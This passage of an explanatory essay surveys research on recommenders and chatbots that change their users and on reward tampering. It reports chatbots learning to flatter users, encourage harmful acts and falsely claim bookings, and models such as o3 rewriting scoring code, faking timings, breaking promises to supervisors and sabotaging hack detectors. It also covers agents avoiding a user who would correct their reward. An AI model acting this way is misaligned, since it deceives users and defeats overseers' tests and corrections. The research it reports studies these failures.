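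Built-in expectations explain why the animal leaves the dark room, but they also weaken what the theory implies for AI agents. If an agent's predictions can include whatever it wants, making them come true is the same as pursuing a goal. A chess program that "predicts" it will win plays the same moves as one that is trying to win. Likewise, an agent that predicted a varied world would act to keep it varied.

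## Recommenders and chatbots that change their users

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, argued in a World Economic Forum podcast that rewarding a system for clicks can have much the same effect as rewarding it for predictability. He says a system can get more clicks by changing people than by sending them what already interests them. It can send a chain of items that "turns them into somebody else", a person more likely to click on whatever comes next. In his account, the system learns to make people more predictable because predictable people bring in more revenue.

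The system can do this without understanding people. A *recommender*, the software that chooses what to show each user, works from perhaps a thousand past responses and learns a rule for picking each next item to get the most clicks in the long run. Russell expects that a recommender that did understand human psychology would be much more effective, so better AI could make the outcome worse.

Russell is more cautious about whether this has already happened. His claim that recommenders have learned to manipulate people rests on mathematical models. He calls the evidence from real platforms suggestive but "not conclusive", because the companies keep the relevant data to themselves.

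### Predictable, engaged and easily pleased

A platform could benefit from three changes in its users. They could become more predictable, meaning that a model makes fewer errors in predicting what they will do. They could become more engaged, clicking more or staying longer. They could also become more easily pleased, giving the same answer a higher rating than they used to.

Suppose a reader wants sport on half of her visits to a news site and politics on the other half, in no particular order. If the site shows her one story per visit, it can expect a click about half the time. If she comes to want only sport, it gets a click every time. In this case, as Russell says, making the reader more predictable gets the site more clicks. But if the site raises another reader's chance of clicking from 10% to 50%, it gets five times as many clicks, and whether he clicks becomes as hard to predict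 as a coin toss. Predictability alone doesn't bring clicks, since a reader who never clicks is perfectly predictable.

A site that is paid for clicks therefore has reason to make people predictable only when this helps it find things they will click on. It can also get more clicks without changing anyone's tastes, for example by showing a reader a cricket column that she would always have liked but didn't know about.

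### Incentives that training can hide

A recommender might never discover that it could gain by changing its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learning system would do so. The paper uses *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in a learning system's inputs caused by its own outputs or actions. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a good collision warning makes drivers brake and so leaves fewer collisions to predict.

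In their terms, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would learn that behaviour more often than chance, and *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. A *hidden incentive* is present but not revealed. For example, a news recommender could improve its accuracy by driving away readers who are hard to predict. That incentive stays hidden if the recommender's training never connects its recommendations with later changes in readership.

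A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it is too weak or because another route to a high score is easier. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests simple enough that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive its training revealed. They called these unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on pieces of code.

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers in every round, and its penalty is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose each number normally has a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both then gives an average penalty of 2 per round. If the learner instead always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second, its average penalty falls by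 more than a third, to about 1.25, even though its predictions for the first number are less accurate.

Plain training passed this test. Like the forecaster with the coin, it did not account for how a prediction would change later data, and a prediction of 0.5 only hurts the score in the current round. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. This adds an *outer loop*, a second process that selects among the learners as they train. If a learner's prediction happens to drift above 0.5, its next round is easier, so it scores well and the outer loop copies it. With large populations, the learners often ended up giving the wrong answer in the current round, which made the next one easier, even though the researchers had not changed the metric.

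### A game against one's past self

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, and the table shows its reward.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

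Krueger and colleagues tested learners in a game where defecting adds half a point in the current round but takes away one point in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The learners were set to maximise only the current reward, so they pass the test by defecting. Cooperation counts as a failure because a learner that gives up points now to improve its later circumstances might also accept fewer clicks today to get more pliable users next month.

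Without an outer loop, the short-sighted learners almost always defected. With population-based training they often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent copying. This happened even when the outer loop evaluated them on a single round, so its horizon was no longer than theirs. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop was responding to a correlation between a learner's past and present choices. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, so it scores 0, while a habitual defector scores −0.5.

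Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action from experience, can make the same mistake without an outer loop. If both previous moves were equally likely, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the two actions can look about equally good to an agent that mostly defects after defecting and cooperates after cooperating. In Krueger and colleagues' main results, Q-learning failed in 3 of the 5 runs shown, with the agent cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It failed in 10 of 30 runs overall.

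Those failures also required a special start, in which the researchers gave the agent an invented memory of losing half a point by defecting and set its previous move to "cooperate". Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect. The result shows that setting an agent to be short-sighted doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it provides little evidence of how often Q-learning goes wrong in practice.

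Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which puts each learner in its own copy of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner gives up points to improve its environment, a competitor gets the benefit, so the outer loop no longer favours the learner that made the sacrifice. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of plain training. The main exception was a population of ten in which learners were copied after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

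### A simulated news site

The same researchers then built a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top of the page, and the reader clicks on something. Readers of that type become more interested in the topic of the top article. They also become more or less likely to use the site, depending on how much the article interested them.

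The recommenders were small neural networks that learned to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, both with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate learners every ten steps. After a few hundred steps, the readership had typically shrunk to a single type. With the outer loop, accuracy improved sooner, the readership and its interests changed faster, and the interests changed more in total.

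More accurate recommenders might change their users more in any case, so the researchers also compared learners with the same accuracy. The outer loop increased user drift only above 60% accuracy, and below that it produced less drift than plain training. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only relatively strong learners could take advantage of the incentive.

The readers drifted because the researchers had programmed them to, and Krueger and colleagues call the site "an extremely crude representation of reality". The pattern also depended on starting with a fairly even mix of readers, and on the readership changing faster than individual interests. The experiment is good evidence that a training method can increase drift when the metric stays the same, but it can't be used to estimate how far real readers would drift.

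On the news site, context swapping made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed when the outer loop was used, and mostly interfered with learning when it wasn't. The copies of the site start with identical readers but soon diverge, so each swap gives a recommender readers it has not adapted to. Real users differ from the start, which would probably make the problem worse.

### Forecasting a change in taste

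A designer could also try to forecast how a recommender would change people before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) train a model to predict how people's preferences change, using records of what they saw and chose. The designer can then run a new recommender on simulated people and see how their preferences change.

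The designer decides which changes to worry about by comparing them with "safe shifts", changes that seem unlikely to be harmful. Carroll and colleagues use two of these. In one, people keep the tastes they began with, and in the other, their tastes develop as they would if a recommender showed them items at random. The designer then trains the recommender to choose items that people would also have valued if they had those tastes.

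Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users and deliberately gave the recommender the incentive that Russell describes. Users with particular tastes chose less randomly, so the recommender could get more engagement from them. The table shows how much value users got from the items they chose, judged by three sets of tastes.

| Recommender | Tastes they ended up with | Tastes they began with | Tastes under random items |
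|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column shows engagement, which the researchers measure by users' tastes at each moment. The long-term recommender achieved the highest engagement by driving most users' tastes towards one spot. The items it led those users to choose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, but less far. The penalty largely prevented the shift, but it reduced engagement by about 30%, to below the short-sighted recommender's level, so a company paid for engagement would need some other reason to adopt it.

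In practice a designer would have to rely on the learned model of users, which may be wrong. In the simulation, the model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But it overestimated the unpenalised recommender, the one that most needed checking, putting its total over the three measures at 8.9 when the true figure was 6.3.

### Chatbots trained for approval

Chatbot users can often rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can use these ratings as a reward in training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot might learn from such ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models.

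In a therapy setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated encouragement highly, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. In a political setting, it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views. In a booking setting, where users could not see that the booking tool had failed, it learned to tell them their tickets were booked.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from clues about their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same as before training on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement or flattery.

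Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes had side effects. For example, the booking chatbot stopped lying about tickets but began talking users out of booking.

Most of this is manipulation or flattery without any lasting change in the user. The therapy and political users arrived with views or desires that the chatbot learned to approve. This is closer to learning what users want than to steering them, although the results are harmful. The clearest case of steering came in a fourth setting, where users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation higher. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks so that more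 of them would try it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

The therapy chatbot also didn't need to make its users alike. It treated each group differently, the opposite of what the foresters did with spruce. A system that can easily learn a new category for every kind of person is under less pressure to make people alike, though it may still exploit them.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

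Something similar but much milder happened in a real product in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model, so the company went ahead. Its release process included no test for sycophancy. The A/B test acted as an outer loop that favoured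 the flattering version.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But a longer horizon also increases the reward a system can get by changing its users, as it did for the long-term recommender in Carroll's simulation. Someone who comes to depend on a chatbot's approval might report being satisfied for years. OpenAI's later promise to test for sycophancy and block releases over bad behaviour seems safer, because it does not depend on whether users are pleased.

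### What flattery does to people

OpenAI's two accounts describe how the model changed but contain little about whether its users did. Randomised experiments provide evidence on users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. After eight rounds of conversation, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again.

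The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. Cheng and colleagues also gave 11 models posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models' responses contradicted that judgment in 51% of cases. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published an expanded version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They again found that a single conversation made people less willing to take responsibility.

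These experiments show real people changing in a way that a rating-based metric would reward. But the experiments measured intentions just after a conversation, so the effect may fade. Each compared two versions of a chatbot, so part of the gap could come from the less agreeable version moving people in the opposite direction. Participants also preferred the flattering chatbot, but this doesn't show that it made them easier to please. To test that, researchers would have to give the same answers to people who had and hadn't spent months with a flattering chatbot, and compare their ratings.

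Serious cases appear to be rare in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. This could still affect a large number of people, given how many use chatbots.

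Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than to the average conversation. A scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. The share of user-rated conversations with such risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why. They studied conversations one at a time, so they could not see whether anyone's preferences changed over weeks or months.

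The evidence on recommenders is older and mixed. Krueger and colleagues cite a study of 50,000 American internet users in which social media and search engines were associated with more exposure to opposing views, but also with a wider ideological gap between users. According to research by Facebook, its news feed algorithm affected the similarity of posts in a person's feed almost as much as the person's choice of friends did. Another study found that recommendations became narrower over time, but this would also happen if the recommender were only learning a person's existing tastes. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of preferences occurs in practice.

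The strongest evidence so far shows that people reward flattery and that flattery affects their judgement. There is much less evidence that platforms have changed people's tastes to keep them engaged, and the least evidence for Russell's specific claim that users have become more predictable. None of the chatbot studies measured predictability, and in the simulations where predictability was a factor, the researchers had built in the conditions that made it advantageous.

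### Which changes are legitimate

Even with perfect data, somebody would have to decide which changes in people's preferences are wrong. Banning them all would be absurd. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review a large body of research showing that people form many of their preferences by acting and choosing. For example, people who choose between two options often value the chosen one more afterward. Schools and public health campaigns deliberately change what people want, and this is widely accepted.

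One person's preferences can also conflict. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants from practical goals, long-term commitments and values. Suppose a man reads celebrity gossip every night and wishes he didn't. A recommender could ease this conflict by helping him quit the habit or by helping him stop minding it, but only the second would keep him clicking.

Carroll and colleagues' two safe shifts are rough attempts to separate harmful changes in taste from harmless ones. The first judges changes against the tastes people began with, so someone who learns to love opera counts as harmed. The second judges them against what would happen under random recommendations. This allows for some natural change, but random recommendations also influence people, and their influence isn't obviously better. The researchers present both as cautious starting points that will sometimes penalise harmless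 changes.

Sharma and colleagues ask instead whether people's judgements and actions still reflect their own deeper values. By this standard, someone who gives up a view about protecting a forest because a chatbot has quietly pressured them has lost something that matters, while someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after buying a GPS device has not. Regret is a poor test of such a loss, because the people whom a system has changed most thoroughly may be the least likely to feel it. The researchers found about 50 cases in which people sent messages that a chatbot had drafted and often regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". In a similar number of cases, people came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other falsehoods, and most expressed no regret.

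Krueger and colleagues' approach avoids some of this difficulty because it concerns the system's incentives, and engineers can examine how they trained a system more easily than they can identify a user's authentic self. They point out that removing an incentive to change people's preferences is different from adding an incentive to preserve them. A music app with no incentive to change its listeners' tastes could still introduce someone to jazz, and that person might become a devoted fan. But the app would have no incentive to make its listeners easier to predict.

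This only works if the incentive stays hidden, and population-based training revealed it in both unit tests. The approach would also rule out some useful products. An app that helps people stop smoking should try to change what they want, and there is a good justification for this if they asked for it while they still wanted to smoke.

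## Tampering with the reward or the measurement

When a chatbot falsely tells users that it has booked their tickets, it gets a good rating by misleading the raters, without booking anything or changing what anyone wants. An agent with access to its own sensors or scoring software can alter the information behind its rating more directly. *Reward tampering* is reward hacking in which the agent changes the reward process itself or the information that reaches it.

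### Four ways to a clean room

Suppose a cleaning robot earns 10 points an hour, minus one for every dirty patch that a ceiling camera shows. It can keep its score high by mopping the floor. It can also hang a cloth over the camera or rewrite the scoring code to award 10 points every time. Or it can move the furniture into the corridor and lock people out so that the floor never gets dirty.

Mopping the floor and emptying the room both change the room so that the category "clean" fits it. Putting a cloth over the camera keeps dirt out of the image but leaves the floor dirty. If the robot rewrites the code that computes its reward, the camera still shows dirt, but the robot gets full marks.

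If the robot's owner measured fit by how well the robot predicted its next camera image, covering the camera with the cloth would give a perfect result, because darkness is easy to predict. An agent rewarded for familiar states does well in a dark room for the same reason. Somebody would have to look at the floor to tell the covered camera apart from good fit.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two types of tampering. In *reward function tampering*, the agent interferes with the program that turns information into a reward, or with the human feedback that trains the program. In *input tampering*, the agent interferes with the information the program receives. In one of the paper's invented examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses the bug to appear to be at its destination, and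 stops driving.

Emptying the room is what Everitt and colleagues call gaming, in which the agent reaches a state that the reward function scores higher than it should. It is neither type of tampering, since the camera and the code still work as intended.

### Drawing an agent's incentives

Everitt and colleagues draw *causal influence diagrams* to work out in advance which kinds of tampering could increase an agent's reward. A square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for a reward, and a circle for anything else that matters. A solid arrow points from one thing to another that it can affect. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, so anything that changes over time needs a new circle for each step.

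The cleaning robot's diagram has three routes from its action to its reward:

- action → room → image → reward
- action → camera → image → reward
- action → scoring code → reward

In this method, an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can do so and the event would raise its reward. Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a route in the diagram from a decision to a reward. If the robot's owner moves the scoring code to a computer that the robot cannot reach, the code no longer lies on any such route, so the robot has no reason to rewrite it. A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot show that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another, and the dependence may be too weak to matter.

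*Agent Incentives* (2021) defines this idea precisely as the *instrumental control incentive*. Suppose an agent makes its best decision, but one variable, X, comes out as it would have under some other decision. If that would change the expected reward, the agent has a control incentive on X. For example, a robot earns 10 points by mopping, which leaves no dirt, while standing idle would leave four dirty patches. If it mopped but the four patches remained, it would earn 6, so it has a control incentive on the state of the floor. *Agent Incentives* proves that whenever a diagram with a single decision has a route from the decision through X to the reward, the incentive exists in at least one situation that fits the diagram.

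Having such an incentive is different from intending to act on it. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a control incentive concerns whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over a variable, whereas intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. An engineer can use a diagram to see that covering the camera might increase the robot's reward, but needs experiments to find out whether a trained robot would do it.

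Small design changes can alter these incentives. A robot that uses the ceiling camera to find dirt would lose useful information by covering the camera. Everitt and colleagues point out that this deterrent disappears if the agent and the reward function use different sensors.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximise the rewards it will receive, whatever code is producing them by then. When it makes a plan at time k, it looks for the highest total of

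R(S_t; Θ_t)

over future times t. S_t is the state of the world at time t, and Θ_t stands for the reward function in use at that time. A plan can raise the total by changing Θ_t. Everitt and colleagues analyse a remedy that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007, in which the agent judges its plans by the reward function in use when it makes them:

R(S_t; Θ_k)

Suppose a neglected room gains two dirty patches an hour, regular mopping keeps it down to one patch, and the robot plans three hours ahead. The table gives the total points the robot expects from each plan.

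| Plan | Judged by the future reward function | Judged by the current one, from images | Judged by the current one, from beliefs about the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mop the floor | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Rewrite the code | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Cover the camera | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| Empty the room | 30 | 30 | 30 |

When the robot judges outcomes by its current reward function, it no longer gains by rewriting the code. It applies today's rule to images of an increasingly dirty room and gets 8, 6 and 4 points. It can still gain by covering the camera, because it controls which images get scored and today's rule gives full marks to an image without dirt.

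Everitt and colleagues take their remedy for input tampering from Bill Hibbard, who proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's beliefs rather than directly on its observations. For example, a robot that remembers hanging up a cloth can predict that dirt that it can't see is building up behind it. The reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly, which may be difficult if they are patterns of numbers inside a neural network.

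Emptying the room scores 30 in every column. Once both remedies are in place, it is the only plan that scores higher than mopping, so measures against tampering can leave reshaping the world as the highest-scoring option. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their remedies do not settle how to specify a good reward function.

A robot built on inverse reward design or a similar idea would have reason to ask before moving the furniture. But Everitt and colleagues warn that agents that learn their goals from people might also interrogate those people forcefully.

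### Protecting the reward function and the model

An agent that judges its plans by its current reward function may try to stop anyone from changing that function. Everitt and colleagues designed a small grid world in which an agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards it for rocks. If the agent passes a user, the user corrects the mistake. An agent that takes into account how the correction would change its later behaviour does best by avoiding the user and collecting rocks. An agent that ignores this effect has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects its reward function and it collects diamonds.

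The same problem can extend to the agent's model of the world. A reward function that reads the agent's beliefs depends on how they are stored. One model might record 90% confidence that a room is clean as (0.9, 0.1), while its replacement records the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). The old reward function would misread the new model, so an agent that plans for this may have an instrumental goal to preserve its present model, including its categories, even if it has no preference for tidiness. This is a theoretical result about one design, and the version of that design that ignores such effects does not have the incentive.

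### Early experiments and frontier models

By 2024 language models could edit files, so researchers could test whether they would tamper with real scoring code. Denison and colleagues, in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), trained a model on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat, from flattering a user's politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave the model access to its own reward code. Although it had never been trained to edit this code, it did so to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. A model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials. The result showed that mild cheating could lead to tampering, though rarely and after training designed to encourage cheating.

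A year later, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, found such behaviour in models that it had not trained to cheat. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on o3, an OpenAI model. In one large set of tasks, o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs. In a set of research-engineering tasks, it hacked in about 30% of runs, and on one of those tasks it hacked every time. METR suggests that o3 may have hacked more in the research-engineering set because it could see the entire scoring function, or because the tasks were harder.

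These runs included both types of tampering. When METR asked o3 to write a fast program, it returned an answer that the scoring system had already calculated. It also interfered with the timing, a form of input tampering, so the program seemed to take almost no time. On another task, o3 replaced the scoring program with one that always reported success, which is reward function tampering.

The model often had enough information to recognise that this was unwanted. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On one task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. It still hacked in 14 of 20 runs when the instructions described the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

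METR paid people to attempt its tasks, with more pay for higher scores, and knew of only one similar hack among them. But they also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to hack its reward, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's production training that were open to those hacks. The model learned to hack and also began to behave badly in other settings. When they asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

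Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable largely prevented this wider misbehaviour, even though the model still learned to hack. The harm therefore seems to have come partly from training the model to do things it had learned to treat as forbidden. The researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the hacks, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to such misbehaviour.

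### Siding with the grader

A model can hack without representing its reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles collecting points and had no concept of a reward. *Reward-seeking* means working out what would earn a reward and acting on it. A reward-seeking model may behave well, for instance by refraining from a hack because the *grader* (the automated process that scores its outputs) would probably catch it.

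Good behaviour alone therefore can't show whether a model does what its designers want or what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. If each copy does what it has learned the grader rewards, the model is following the grader rather than OpenAI's leaders. The researchers used documents because a model that reads about the grader's preferences in its instructions may suspect a test.

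They applied this to copies of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
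| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Before seeing any of the documents, the late model already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The model became much more honest, but apparently because honesty was now rewarded. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar pattern in a second test, where the model could avoid a penalty by falsifying reports to a regulator.

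The researchers also checked their method on models with known habits. They trained three models to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders, and in short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. Another model, trained to hack, followed the grader's preferences on coding style far more than the original model, and the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points.

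The increase during training may not happen in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such increase.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers who train a model on many kinds of task to prevent narrow tricks may succeed, but they may also encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

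Suppose a model trains on 10,000 attempts at one kind of task. A trick that works only on that kind of task can earn a reward up to 10,000 times. If those attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward at most 100 times, while working out what the grader rewards can still do so up to 10,000 times.

In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning that is rarer at the start of training can still become dominant by the end if the training is more varied. The boundary between the cases where it becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when starting probability and variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

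Varied training should favour both reward-seeking and doing what the developers want, because both work across many tasks. Reward-seeking has an advantage where the grader makes mistakes and a model can get more reward by following the grader anyway. Better graders would reduce this advantage. But a reward-seeking model that was never trained with a faulty grader could look the same as one that followed its developers' wishes.

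### Cheating that spreads between agents

Hacking can also spread without any further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. They had instructions not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete as specified. They could see a shared record of their teammates' work, which usually labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it did not.

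In the main experiments, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of the difference to a sentence telling the teams that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats helped less than one might expect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. The record may have shown them both what the team allowed and a method that worked. An honest teammate's warning reduced cheating to 20% when the cheat had no label, but 82% of agents still cheated when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

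Vaid also planted one cheat in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, after seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% otherwise. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes.

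These agents had fixed parameters, so the experiments did not reward them for learning to cheat. The label "accepted" worked much like a ranking or a grade of wheat. The agents could tell from it what would pass, and many of them then produced it.

### Are the tasks to blame?

One could object that these studies mostly show what happens when people set bad tests. An honest agent could not pass Vaid's problems. METR found far more hacking where agents could read the scoring function, and it acknowledges that models may see some tasks as games where unusual solutions are part of the challenge. On one task, it counted agents as hacking when they tried to read an answer file that didn't exist. A person who exploits a loophole in a puzzle might never falsify accounts at work. Fixing the tests might remove most of the behaviour.

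Vaid's results provide some support for this. Adding a note that the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% in one model, but only from 95% to 81% in another. The high rates in these experiments are a poor guide to how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

But a flawed task cannot fully explain the behaviour, because models respond to the same flaw differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That result may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' hacks far more often than an OpenAI model did.

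Habits learned from flawed tasks can also appear elsewhere. METR's tests gave o3 no reward for a high score, so METR takes the hacking there as a sign of what o3 had learned in training. Che and Wu (2026) found in *Greed Is Learned* that training can make an agent chase a visible payoff, such as a balance or a score, at the expense of its real task, and that the agent keeps doing this in kinds of tasks it was not trained on. Workplaces also have flawed measures. The law schools that hired their own graduates to improve their rankings were responding to a bad formula, but applicants still got misleading figures.

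### Following the score or tidying the world

Together, these experiments provide strong evidence that training can produce systems that take unintended routes to a score, sometimes against explicit instructions. They provide little evidence about a drive for tidy categories. When o3 interfered with the timing, its program did not become any faster, and Vaid's agents did not remove the kinds of problem they found hard. None of the studies gave a model a choice between improving its categories and changing the world to fit them.

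The late version of o3 is even some evidence against such a drive. It kept or broke its promise depending on what it had learned the grader rewarded. An agent like this would tidy the world only when doing so raised its score, just as the sorting robot accepts cartons once they earn a bonus. The argument about varied training supports the same expectation, because such an agent should earn at least as much reward as one that always tidies the world.

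An AI system may also be less likely to reshape the world while it can tamper with its reward or measurements. A robot that can record a room as clean has no need to empty it. If its owner secures the camera and the code, the robot may go back to mopping, or it may start moving the furniture, and the camera would show a clean floor in both cases.

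## How software, websites and people are being adapted to AI systems

In much of the adaptation to AI visible today, people change things before the system has done anything, as the owner of a cleaning robot might move furniture out of its way. Engineers rearrange code so that AI agents can work on it, and job applicants rewrite their applications for the software that will score them. AI agents sometimes make such changes themselves, but more often their operators or the people whose work they judge make them.

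### A codebase arranged for an agent

In August 2025 a small team at OpenAI started a software product with an empty repository, the store that holds a project's files and their history. The team made a rule that no person would write any of the code, so Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote all of it. Five months later the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside the company. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, estimates that this took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, and says the repository is "optimized first for Codex's legibility".

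This is legibility in Scott's sense, with a coding agent in place of the state. Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo attributes more to Codex's environment than to Codex itself. When Codex failed at something, the engineers usually asked what it lacked, such as a tool or a written rule, and had Codex add it, rather than telling it to try harder.

The team began with the structure of the program. Every area of the product, such as its settings, has the same layers in the same order, and dependencies between the layers may run in only one direction. Features that every area needs, such as logging in, must enter through a single interface. Codex also wrote *linters*, programs that check code against rules, to reject any change that breaks the structure. Their error messages include instructions for fixing the problem, because an agent will read them. Lopopolo says teams usually put off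 such a strict design until they have hundreds of engineers, but this team started with three.

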